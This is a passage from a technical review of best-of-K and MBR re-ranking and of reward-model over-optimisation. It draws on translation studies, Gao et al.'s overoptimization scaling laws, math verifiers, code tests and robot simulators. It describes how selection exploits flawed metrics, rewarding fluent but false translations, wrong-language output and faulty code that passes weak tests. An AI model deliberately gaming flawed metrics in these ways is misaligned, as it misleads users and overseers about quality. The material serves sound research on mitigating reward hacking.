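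The methods that beat greedy decoding all used several metrics. For the rank average, each metric ranks the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the program returns the candidate with the lowest average rank. Suppose three metrics rank one candidate 0, 90 and 81, and another 10, 12 and 8. The averages are 57 and 10, so the second candidate wins, even though the first metric ranks the other one first. Using ranks also means the metrics' scores don't need a common scale. Developers combine reward models in similar ways.

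The best-known version used only metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET, BLEURT, YiSi and several word-overlap formulas. It beat greedy decoding with p < 0.001, and its average penalty was lower in all six language pairs. The gain of 0.25 points equals one fewer minor error in every four segments.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that different metrics favour different bad translations, so combining them cancels part of each metric's bias. Comparing two of the shortlist methods in the table tests this fairly directly. For the four language pairs outside Africa, both methods used MetricX-QE alone to cut the pool to 32 candidates and differed only in how they chose from that shortlist. Choosing with several metrics instead of MetricX lowered the penalty from 2.13 to 1.69 for German, from 2.81 to 2.55 for Chinese into English, from 0.86 to 0.70 for Hindi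 and from 1.84 to 1.39 for Malayalam. Adding MetricX, a close relative of MetricX-QE, helped much less than adding a wider range of metrics.

### How fluent but false translations win

One test segment came from a Chinese customer review. The writer had phoned to ask whether an order had shipped, and the seller replied that it had not but could go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this correctly, with one minor fluency error. MBR with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the seller says "they don't have it in stock yet". The sentence reads naturally, but the source doesn't mention stock. The rater gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy and one for fluency.

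MetricX still gave the candidate a much better score than the greedy translation when the team used a human reference (0.26 against 0.66, where lower is better), so MBR's comparison of candidates with one another does not fully explain why it won. COMET, CometKiwi and MetricX-QE gave the greedy translation a better score. The rank average therefore selected a translation with two minor fluency errors instead of the false candidate.

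Chinese-to-English translation shows the same pattern on a larger scale. The penalty for accuracy errors rose from 1.72 with greedy decoding to between 2.00 and 2.57 with the five single metrics tested on this pair, while the penalty for fluency errors fell from 0.42 to between 0.24 and 0.39. Re-ranking with any of the five produced translations that read better but misrepresented the source more often.

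The pattern of worse accuracy and better fluency was less consistent in the other languages. From English to German, accuracy also got worse with all five single metrics, but fluency improved with only two. Across all six language pairs, MBR with MetricX left fluency almost unchanged. Its improvements were in the "other" category, and the extra accuracy errors outweighed them.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell partly because MetricX doesn't use the source text, so if many samples contain the same fluent but invented detail, MBR counts the repetition as support for it. This can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE does use the source and the translations it chose had even more accuracy errors. Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET gave small penalties for wrong names and numbers, which suggests another reason. If a metric hardly penalises a false detail, small differences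 in style will decide which translation it ranks highest.

### Large gains with Qwen models

A year later, human ratings showed the opposite in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025). The study sampled up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, and chose among them with a small version of CometKiwi. Four bilingual annotators gave ESA scores to 50 segments translated from English into Japanese, for five model sizes.

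| Model size (parameters) | K = 1 | K = 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human reference scored 73.5, slightly below the best re-ranked output. Tan and colleagues conclude that small models with K = 1,024 consistently outperform larger models with K = 1, often by a wide margin. In the table, the smaller model scores higher in seven of the ten possible comparisons, two of them by less than half a point. The re-ranked 3-billion-parameter model scored below a single sample from the 32-billion-parameter model.

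The gains for the two smallest models are too big to dismiss as noise, but those for the largest are less certain. The paper gives no confidence intervals. If the change in score had a standard deviation of 20 points across segments, the average over 50 segments would have a standard error of 2.8, and a gain of 5.2 would be less than two standard errors from zero.

Annotators judged translations only at K = 1 and K = 1,024, although the team planned to add other values, so the ratings don't show whether quality peaked between those two. In the normal model described earlier, K = 16 would give 54% of the gain at K = 1,024 with a small fraction of the computation.

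### Chinese text in Icelandic translations

The same method failed for translation from English into Icelandic, a language that most of the Qwen models handled badly. As K rose, scores on every neural metric improved steadily, while BLEU and chrF++ fell substantially for all model sizes except the largest. The chosen translations often switched partway through into another language, usually Chinese (code-switching).

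Tan and colleagues follow the translation of one sentence about the oversight of prisons as the number of candidates, K, increases. With K = 1, the output was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30 on CometKiwi. With K = 64, the selected output was still garbled and scored 0.36. With K = 256, it contained a long passage of Chinese and scored 0.41. With K = 1,024, it was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80.

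CometKiwi's input explains much of this. The metric receives the source sentence and the candidate, but no instruction about the target language. Judged on those alone, a fluent Chinese translation of an English sentence is good, and the Icelandic candidates it competed with made little sense. As with the rare faults described earlier, the fault in this example didn't reach the output until K was in the hundreds. A developer could discard candidates in the wrong language before scoring them, but would first have to know that the problem existed.

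No human judge rated the Icelandic translations, so the evidence is the fall in word overlap and the examples that the researchers inspected. The examples are essential because word overlap can fall even when translations improve, as in Freitag's study, where it fell sharply. For the six better-supported language pairs, BLEU and chrF++ also fell slightly once K passed about 32, yet annotators gave the re-ranked Japanese translations higher scores.

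### Human evidence from 2026

*Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of producing candidate translations. In parallel sampling, the model translates the same source independently each time. In sequential sampling, it sees its earlier attempts and has to improve on them. They used Qwen3-32B with K = 30 and chose the highest-scoring candidate from each pool with a larger version of CometKiwi. Annotators then compared translations for accuracy, fluency and style in five languages.

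Annotators rated the chosen sequential translation above the model's first attempt on accuracy, fluency and style. That result doesn't show how much selection helped, because the second attempt was already better than the first without any metric. Between the two re-ranked outputs, annotators found the sequential one more fluent and better in style, and the parallel one more accurate. Both were chosen with the same metric, so the difference came from the candidates. Wu and colleagues suspect that the source sentence has less influence on each new attempt as the conversation grows. They warn that users have difficulty detecting translations that are fluent but unfaithful.

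*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tested metrics against existing human scores. It used about 200 paragraphs for each of two language pairs, English–Chinese and English–Russian, with eight translations of each paragraph and their ESA scores taken from the previous year's contest. A random pick would find the best of the eight translations 12.5% of the time. QE metrics ranked it first in 14% to 18% of cases for Chinese and 11% to 18% for Russian.

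Language-model judges did better, at least for Russian. The team's chosen judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared every pair of translations in both orders, which takes 56 comparisons for eight candidates. The translation with the most wins was the best one in 36% of cases for Russian and 20% for Chinese. The Chinese figure is only two points above the best QE metric's, and its standard error is nearly three points, so the judge may not have been better at finding the single best translation. It was clearly better at ordering all eight, with a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.22, compared with 0.05 for the best metric.

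The judges were also far more capable models than the QE metrics, so these results don't show that pairwise comparison is better than separate scoring. Landesberg's tests used the same model to judge both ways. Pairwise judging recovered far more of the possible gain than separate scoring when there were two candidates, but less in two small tests with larger sets.

The eight translations also came from different systems instead of one model's samples, which could have made the metrics more or less accurate. Differences between systems may be larger and easier to detect. But many contest entries had already been chosen by re-ranking. If their developers used CometKiwi or MetricX to do this, every entry would already score well on those metrics, and the remaining differences in score would be of little use for choosing among them. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

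Human evidence is still missing for longer texts. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) reports no clear saturation point as the pool of candidates grew, but it included no human evaluation. The paper lists this as a limitation, partly because human ratings would have shown how much the choices overfit the metrics.

### Why the verdicts differ

Judging from the designs, the baseline accounts for some of the disagreement between Kovacs's results and Tan's, though neither team tested this. For K = 1, Tan and colleagues used a random sample drawn at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They removed only the least likely tokens, those outside the top 95% of probability. Small models often make errors when sampled this way, and re-ranking then gets credit for fixing errors that greedy decoding might have avoided.

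Suppose a metric has a within-prompt correlation of 0.2 with quality. Under the normal model, choosing the highest-scoring of 128 candidates then improves quality by about half a standard deviation over a random sample. If greedy output is also half a standard deviation better than a random sample, re-ranking will clearly beat random sampling but be no better than greedy decoding.

The baseline can't fully explain the results, though. Freitag's and Fernandes's teams compared re-ranking with beam search, which is at least as strong a baseline as a random sample, and still found significant gains.

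Kovacs and colleagues favour a hypothesis based on the strength of the generator. Older translation models wrote awkwardly, so a metric that rewarded fluent text could improve their output a lot. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent and had lower penalties than the human references in five of the six language pairs. On this hypothesis, little fluency was left to gain, so the metric's tolerance of false content did more harm than its reward for fluency did good.

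The largest ESA gains went to the smallest Qwen models, and Fernandes's small models benefited more consistently than the large ones, which fits the idea that selection helps weaker generators more. But Gemini's greedy translations had their highest error penalty in Chinese-to-English, and selecting with any of the five single metrics made the output worse there. This suggests that a weak generator is not enough for selection to help, although the comparison is rough because the texts and raters differed between languages.

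There is also direct evidence that selection can be harmful when the generator is weak. Freitag's team repeated their experiment with a model about a quarter of the size. MBR with BLEURT lowered translators' ratings of this model's output from 4.31 with beam search to 3.55, whereas it had raised the larger model's ratings from 4.47 to 4.67. The smaller model's BLEURT score also improved slightly with MBR, despite the lower ratings.

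To find out where the harm arose, Freitag and colleagues took candidates from one model and stand-in references from the other. The BLEURT score was 76.2 with candidates from the large model and references from the small one, and 73.0 with the roles reversed. Poor candidates did more damage than poor references, at least as measured by the metric itself.

This seems to contradict the gains that Fernandes and colleagues found with small models, probably because the two teams generated their candidates differently. Freitag's team sampled from the model's full distribution, which for a weak model includes many bad translations. Fernandes and colleagues used beam search for the small models, because re-ranked plain samples had usually scored below the baseline on automatic metrics. A weak model leaves more room for re-ranking to improve the output, but it also produces more bad candidates that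 the metric might overrate, and which effect is larger depends on the candidates being scored.

The choice of metric explains less than one might expect. Tan's study used CometKiwi to choose its successful Japanese translations, but in Kovacs's study, choosing with a larger member of the same family made English-to-German translations significantly worse than greedy decoding, with a penalty of 2.96 compared with 2.22 for greedy decoding. Kovacs's raters did not judge translations chosen with BLEURT, the metric behind the early gains. The team instead estimated BLEURT's usefulness from its correlation with the MQM scores they had collected. It did about as well as the metrics they had tested, so they don't expect it would have changed the result. They acknowledge that the estimate is imperfect because it covers only translations that had already been selected.

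Differences in the rating method probably matter little. An overall score might penalise a fluent translation with one false detail less than MQM, which penalises such errors heavily. Fernandes's team used both an overall rating and MQM on the large models' translations. COMET-QE alone came last under both, and for each language pair the same method came first under both. The type of text doesn't seem to matter much either. Kovacs's team compared news, reviews, speech, manuals and social media posts, and found no clear effect on how well selection worked.

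Small samples leave room for chance in all of these results. The Japanese result depends on 50 segments. Kovacs's study covered far more, but only one person rated each translation, and the team would have preferred several. None of these studies had people rate a greedy translation, a random sample and re-ranked outputs at several values of K, all from the same model. That comparison would show how much of a reported gain comes from good selection rather than a weak starting point.

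## Tests with automatic stand-ins for the human judge

Researchers who want to trace quality over the full range of K need judgements of the chosen outputs at many values of K, for many prompts and for every metric they test. People usually can't provide nearly that many, so most full curves come from experiments in which an automatic stand-in supplies the "true" quality. The stand-in may be a larger reward model, a known answer, a set of tests or a simulator.

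A stand-in also makes a more precise method affordable. Researchers sample one large pool of N candidates per prompt, score every candidate with both the metric and the stand-in, and calculate the average result for every smaller K. Number the candidates from the lowest metric score to the highest, and let $Q_j$ be the stand-in's score for candidate $j$. In a random subset of K candidates, candidate $j$ wins if the subset consists of $j$ and K − 1 of the candidates below it. The winner's average quality is therefore

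$$\hat{Q}_K = \sum_{j=K}^{N} \frac{\binom{j-1}{K-1}}{\binom{N}{K}}\, Q_j.$$

With N = 4 and K = 2, there are six pairs. The top candidate wins three of them, the second wins two and the third wins one. One of the experiments below used 128 prompts with 8,192 candidates each, which required over a million scores from the stand-in. At one minute per rating, human judges would have needed about 17,500 hours.

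### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, used each one to re-rank new answers, and measured quality by the gold score of the chosen answers.

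As K grew, the small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over a single random answer, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-K, the KL divergence is $\log K - (K-1)/K$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain.

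The slope of this curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. At twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large, the gain is back to zero.

With the invented values $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.25, the peak is at $d$ = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and K is about 150.

| K | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in quality |
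|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain stays within 5% of its maximum between K = 64 and K = 1,024, so a developer could stop at 64 and lose little. The gain would not disappear until K reached about 24 million.

The K at which quality peaks, however, depends heavily on $\beta$. It would be about 6 if $\beta$ were 0.5 instead of 0.25, and about 24 million if $\beta$ were 0.125. The formula is therefore of limited use for choosing K in advance, because a modest error in estimating $\beta$ could put the chosen K far from the best one.

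Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying different ones on their data, not by deriving it from theory. After settling on it from results up to K = 1,000, they ran an experiment up to K = 60,000 and report that its predictions were accurate. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily large $d$, because the loss it predicts grows with the square of $d$, while for normally distributed quality the loss from even the worst metric is at most proportional to $d$. The formula's curve also always has a single peak, which the curve for a real metric need not have.

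In the normal model, quality rises by roughly $\rho\sqrt{2}\,d$, which is the same formula with $\alpha = \rho\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta = 0$. Random noise therefore lowers $\alpha$ but never produces a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. They did not test this explanation separately.

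### What moves the curve

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and the answers selected with them reached higher gold scores. Both constants changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, so each tenfold increase in parameters changed them by a similar amount. The trend does not extend to very small models. Gao and colleagues left out two with fewer than 3 million parameters because their accuracy was close to chance.

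More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold scores than one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave substantially better ones.

Gao and colleagues expected two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons to be equally robust to selection, whatever their size and training data, but at K = 1,000 they found only weak evidence for this. Held-out error is therefore some guide to robustness, but a developer can't rely on it alone.

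A stronger generator gained less from re-ranking but was no more prone to over-optimisation. When the team replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score started higher and rose less. It peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the metric's score and the gold score was nearly the same. This fits part of Kovacs and colleagues' explanation for Gemini's translations, that a good generator leaves less room for improvement. There was no sign that selection does more harm with a better generator, but two generators are too few to settle the matter.

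The team also trained models by reinforcement learning against the same reward models. Training needed far more KL divergence than re-ranking for the same change in quality. The two methods looked much more alike at equal metric scores, as they had to the labellers in Stiennon's summary experiments. KL divergence is thus a useful scale for comparing values of K, but a poor one for comparing re-ranking with training.

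### What the gold model leaves out

These curves show how highly one reward model, the gold model, scores the outputs that another reward model picks. They reflect human judgment only to the extent that the gold model's errors don't matter. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the gold score will stay high while a reader would see quality fall. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated, and theirs shared the GPT-3 architecture.

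One question in their paper, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the problem on a small scale. With K = 10, re-ranking by a 12-million-parameter reward model returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. With K = 100, it returned an answer about tornadoes, which the small model scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored −0.34. With K = 30,000, it returned a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The gold model scored this wrong answer 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge.

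The gold model was also more consistent than people, since it always labels the same pair the same way, while the labellers in Stiennon's and Nakano's experiments often disagreed. People can also prefer an answer that only appears to meet their needs, as GopherCite's raters did with the Red Bull slogan. Gao and colleagues describe this gap between labels and real intent as a further source of over-optimisation that their experiment could not capture.

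Human judgments support the general shape of the stand-ins' curves, since summaries chosen by ROUGE also got better and then worse. The evidence for where exactly the curves rise and fall is weaker, because Nakano's team checked a stand-in reward model against people only up to K = 64, and a stand-in's curve often falls only after that.

### How much the training data allows

Four years later, Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with newer models and asked how the achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the metric. Their paper writes K for the KL budget, the largest divergence that selection may use. With $D$ for that budget instead, the law is roughly

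$$\text{gain} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$, as before, is the share of responses relevant to a prompt. The smaller of the two ceilings described earlier, one from selection strength and one from training data, limits the gain.

The new proof shows that a suitable metric can come close to that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, a researcher could compare every pair among 774 responses and so rank them completely. The metric then only has to pick the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. When both the budget and the number of relevant comparisons are large, this guarantees a gain of at least about $1/\sqrt{2}$ of the limit.

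If 1 in 1,000 responses were relevant to a typical prompt ($p$ = 0.001), 300,000 comparisons would give $\log(pM)$ = 5.7, and the two limits would meet at a K of about 800. But $p$ is hard to measure, and the paper describes it as a stylised quantity, so a developer can't use the formula to choose K.

In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from a different family, Qwen3, so shared errors are somewhat less likely than in Gao's design. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached at any K up to 8,192.

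For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak gains, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The returns from more data clearly diminish, but the exact formula is less certain because $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ are hard to tell apart over this range. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and the difference was not statistically significant, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies.

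The team increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons, so collecting more comparisons for the same few prompts might help less.

In a second version of the experiment, the gold model's preferences were probabilistic, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the originals. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. This makes the result more relevant to human raters, whose verdicts are also noisy, though their mistakes are not all random.

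These results do not settle whether quality falls after its peak, because a proxy's highest gain is the same whether quality later drops or stays level. The paper plots complete curves for four dataset sizes, but its text doesn't report whether they fall or level off. The theory implies a plateau, because it limits the gain without predicting a loss. Its ideal metric gives each response the average quality that the comparisons imply, so choosing a higher score never lowers expected quality. Real reward models have no such guarantee, and with Gao's, choosing a higher score sometimes did lower expected quality.

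### Mathematics problems with known answers

When a task has a known answer, researchers can check the chosen output without relying on another model. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using school-level problems that take two to eight steps. They sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then used these labels to train a verifier, a reward model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

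With a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier, the share of test problems solved rose until K = 400 and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger pools contain more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used K = 100 for most of their work because it gave most of the benefit with modest computation.

Re-ranking still clearly improved on normal use of the model. With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model with K = 100 slightly outperformed a single solution from a 175-billion-parameter model. The single solutions came from greedy decoding, so the gain isn't due to a weak random baseline. Re-ranking didn't help with small training sets, much as Gao's reward models needed a minimum amount of data.

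The team also chose the final answer by a vote among the highest-ranked solutions, which keeps one overrated solution from deciding the result by itself. Suppose the verifier's top five solutions, in order, give 12, 15, 15, 9 and 15. Best-of-K returns 12, while a vote among the five returns 15. Voting worked best with the top three to five solutions when there were 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 when there were 3,200. This kind of voting requires answers that a program can recognise as identical, so it doesn't carry over directly to summaries or translations.

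The fall after K = 400 is not a general rule for mathematics, since accuracy levelled off in the experiment by Brown and colleagues described earlier. The two experiments used different verifiers and different problems, and either difference could explain the contrast.

A correct final answer is also an imperfect standard, because some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning and are still labelled correct in both the training data and the test. In one example from Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier gave such a solution a low score. This counted as an error in the test, although a teacher marking the working might also have marked the solution down.

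### Code that passes weak tests

Programmers often check code with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Brown and colleagues point out that such tests can pass faulty programs or reject correct ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when a system samples programs until one passes, up to K attempts. Unlike ordinary re-ranking, this method accepts or rejects each program instead of ranking them, and it returns nothing if every attempt fails.

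For a single task, let $c$ be the chance that a sampled program is correct and $w$ the chance that it is wrong but passes. Assume that correct programs always pass. Within K attempts, the chance of returning a correct program is

$$\frac{c}{c+w}\left(1-(1-c-w)^K\right).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one program passes. It approaches 1 as K grows, but the fraction in front doesn't change, so if one in five passing programs is faulty, accuracy on that task can't exceed 80%.

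Accuracy in this formula never falls as K grows, but a larger K can make the system less useful. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are easy, with $c$ = 50% and $w$ = 1%, and half are hard, with $c$ = 1% and $w$ = 4%. A correct program scores 1 point, a faulty one scores −1 and no program scores 0.

| K | Correct program | Faulty program | No program | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 2.5% | 72.0% | 0.23 |
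| 5 | 49.9% | 10.0% | 40.1% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 53.0% | 17.0% | 30.0% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 59.0% | 40.7% | 0.3% | 0.18 |

The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks. Later attempts mainly go to the hard ones, where a passing program is usually wrong. The best K is 5 here, and it drops to 2 if the penalty for a faulty program is 4 points. No value of K brings accuracy above about 59%, so a model that solves 60% of the tasks at its first attempt would be more accurate than this one at any K.

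Stroebl and colleagues found both effects in real models. They accepted programs that passed the original unit tests for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, and then checked those programs with much more extensive tests. Among the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were faulty when they came from weaker models. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

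One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this fault because they contained only whole numbers. Across the experiment, faulty programs followed the requested naming and commenting rules less often than correct ones did, so weak tests let through code that was worse in other respects too.

When the penalty for a faulty program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best K was at most 5 for all four models in the main comparison. With higher penalties, it was sometimes best not to attempt a task. With lower penalties, the best K varied between models. The share of faulty programs rose sharply with K for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, so their best K was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

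These declines come from the penalty for faulty code, since accuracy alone doesn't fall as K grows. They apply to systems that can return nothing when no output is good enough. Ordinary best-of-K always returns something, so an extra bad candidate that scores well often replaces another bad output instead of a harmless refusal. Much of the effect came from the tasks with the poorest tests, which suggests that better tests would help more than a carefully chosen K.

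### Robot actions scored by a faulty simulator

Re-ranking can also choose what a robot does next. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested this on 60 simulated tasks, such as handing over a drink can or placing an apple on a plate. The model π0.5 proposed K short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the outcome of each, and a formula scored the outcomes, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot carried out the first five steps of the highest-scoring sequence, then the process repeated. An attempt at a task could involve up to 40 selections.

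The researchers deliberately put errors into the simulator that scored the candidates. In one version, the predicted positions of objects were off by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot then acted in an accurate simulation, so the researchers could count how often it completed a task without breaking a safety rule, which they call safe completion.

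| Tasks and simulator error | K | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation | Attempts per K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 tasks, average of the three errors | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% | 600 per error |
| All 60 tasks, no error | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% | 600 |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |
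| Handing over a drink can, wrong positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |

Over all 60 tasks, re-ranking with a faulty simulator helped a little, achieving about half of the accurate simulator's gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations. The lower rows show four falls, but Khattar and colleagues state that they chose these groups after seeing the results and that the groups overlap.

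This selection matters because the samples are small. The fall from 82% to 70% is a change from 41 to 35 safe completions out of 50, which could arise by chance even in a group chosen in advance. The researchers later extended the comparison to 18 attempts per task and found a similar fall, from 77% to 64%, but the pattern for the obstacle tasks became weaker. With 60 tasks, three kinds of error and six values of K to choose from, some large falls would appear even if K had no effect.

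The fall from 82% to 70% also lacks one of the usual signs of gaming the metric, because the average predicted score of the chosen actions fell too. In a fixed set of candidates, a larger K can't lower the winning score. But each action changes the situation in which the robot makes its next choice, so the averages for K = 30 and K = 75 come from different situations.

A test on saved situations gives better evidence of how the errors work. Khattar and colleagues took 40 of the tasks with wrong object positions, kept only the actions that the simulator predicted to be safe, and chose the action with the best progress score in each situation. The number of choices that actually broke a safety rule rose from 95 with K = 5 to 161 with K = 75. Part of this rise may come from the way they counted, because they left out situations where no action was predicted to be safe. There were 268 of these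 with K = 5 and none with K = 75.

The team also tried two remedies with K = 75. One was soft selection, which picks a candidate at random but favours higher scores, so that a single overrated candidate isn't always chosen. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to $e^{sR/\sigma}$, where $R$ is its score, $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the scores and $s$ sets how strongly selection favours high scores. At $s = 0$ every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and at very high $s$ the method becomes ordinary best-of-K.

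Soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the arm was too weak, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too responsive. The gain was smaller when object positions were wrong, from 44.5% to 45.8%. Violations fell in all three cases. These figures are probably somewhat too favourable, because the researchers used the same attempts to identify the best of four values of $s$, which differed between the errors. Two of the results exceed the 49.8% that best-of-K achieved with an accurate simulator. That could be chance, or the score, which looks only five steps ahead, may be an imperfect guide to finishing a task safely.

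The other remedy changed the weights of safety and progress to suit each kind of error. With the over-responsive arm, it raised safe completions on the hardest human-safety tasks to 43 of 50 attempts, from 34 for soft selection with the original weights. Across the 57 tasks not used to set the weights, safe completion with this arm rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. For the weak arm, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. When object positions were wrong, the fitted weight for safety was zero, and both safe completion and violations increased.

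## Methods that limit over-optimisation and how well they work

Researchers have tried to limit over-optimisation by selecting less strongly, lowering the scores of unusual candidates, combining several metrics, and changing how MBR adds up its comparisons. The results below come from stand-in judges, known answers or other metrics. Only the translation studies described earlier provide human evidence, and in them combinations of metrics, such as the rank average, did better than single metrics.

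### Softer selection

Best-of-K returns the top-scoring candidate however narrow its lead. Soft best-of-K, the rule used in the robot tests, instead picks one of the K candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. If candidate $i$ has score $s_i$, the program returns it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta s_j}}.$$

A larger $\beta$ makes selection stricter. The rule needs the same K generations and K scores as best-of-K.

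Soft selection loses a little quality when the metric ranks the best candidate first, but it reduces the loss when the metric overrates a worse one. In the earlier example, a fifth candidate of quality 0.60 scores 0.85 and beats the best candidate, which has quality 0.90 and scores 0.80. If the other three candidates have quality 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, soft selection with $\beta = 10$ picks the overrated candidate 60% of the time and the best one 36%. Expected quality is 0.71, compared with 0.60 for best-of-K. Without the overrated candidate, soft selection averages 0.88, compared with 0.90 for best-of-K.

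Soft selection depends on the scale of the scores, while best-of-K uses only their order. In the rare-fault example, 1% of candidates have a defect and a score of 6, while ordinary scores follow a standard normal distribution. With a very large pool and $\beta = 1$, the ordinary outputs that soft selection returns score one standard deviation above the mean on average, about the same as with best-of-4. But soft selection returns a faulty output 71% of the time, compared with 4% for best-of-4, because it gives a score of 6 a weight of $e^6$, or about 400.

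Khalaf and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by converting scores to percentiles. With percentile scores and a large pool, $\beta$ works much like K. Setting $\beta = 7$ gives a 6.8% chance of a faulty output, the same as best-of-7. A developer who has generated a thousand candidates can use soft selection to undo the effect of sampling too many, but sampling only seven would give about the same quality for far less computation.

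Best-of-Poisson makes K itself random. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, samples that many candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Averaging the best-of-K density $K u^{K-1}$ over the random K gives the density of the winner's percentile $u$:

$$q_\mu(u) = (\mu u + 1)\, e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

The method needs $\mu + 1$ candidates on average, and $\mu$ can take any positive value, so a developer can adjust the strength of selection more finely than with whole numbers of candidates. Khalaf and colleagues also show that it achieves nearly the best possible trade-off between the average score and the KL divergence. For the same average percentile, its divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum. A good trade-off for the metric's score doesn't make a flawed metric safer.

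### Setting the strength with HedgeTune

These rules leave the developer to choose K, $\beta$ or $\mu$. HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, chooses the setting from a sample of outputs that have both a metric score and a measure of true quality. It converts the metric scores to percentiles, then looks for the setting at which a small increase would leave expected quality unchanged. For best-of-K, differentiating the percentile formula gives the condition

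$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + K \log u)\, u^{K-1}\, du = 0,$$

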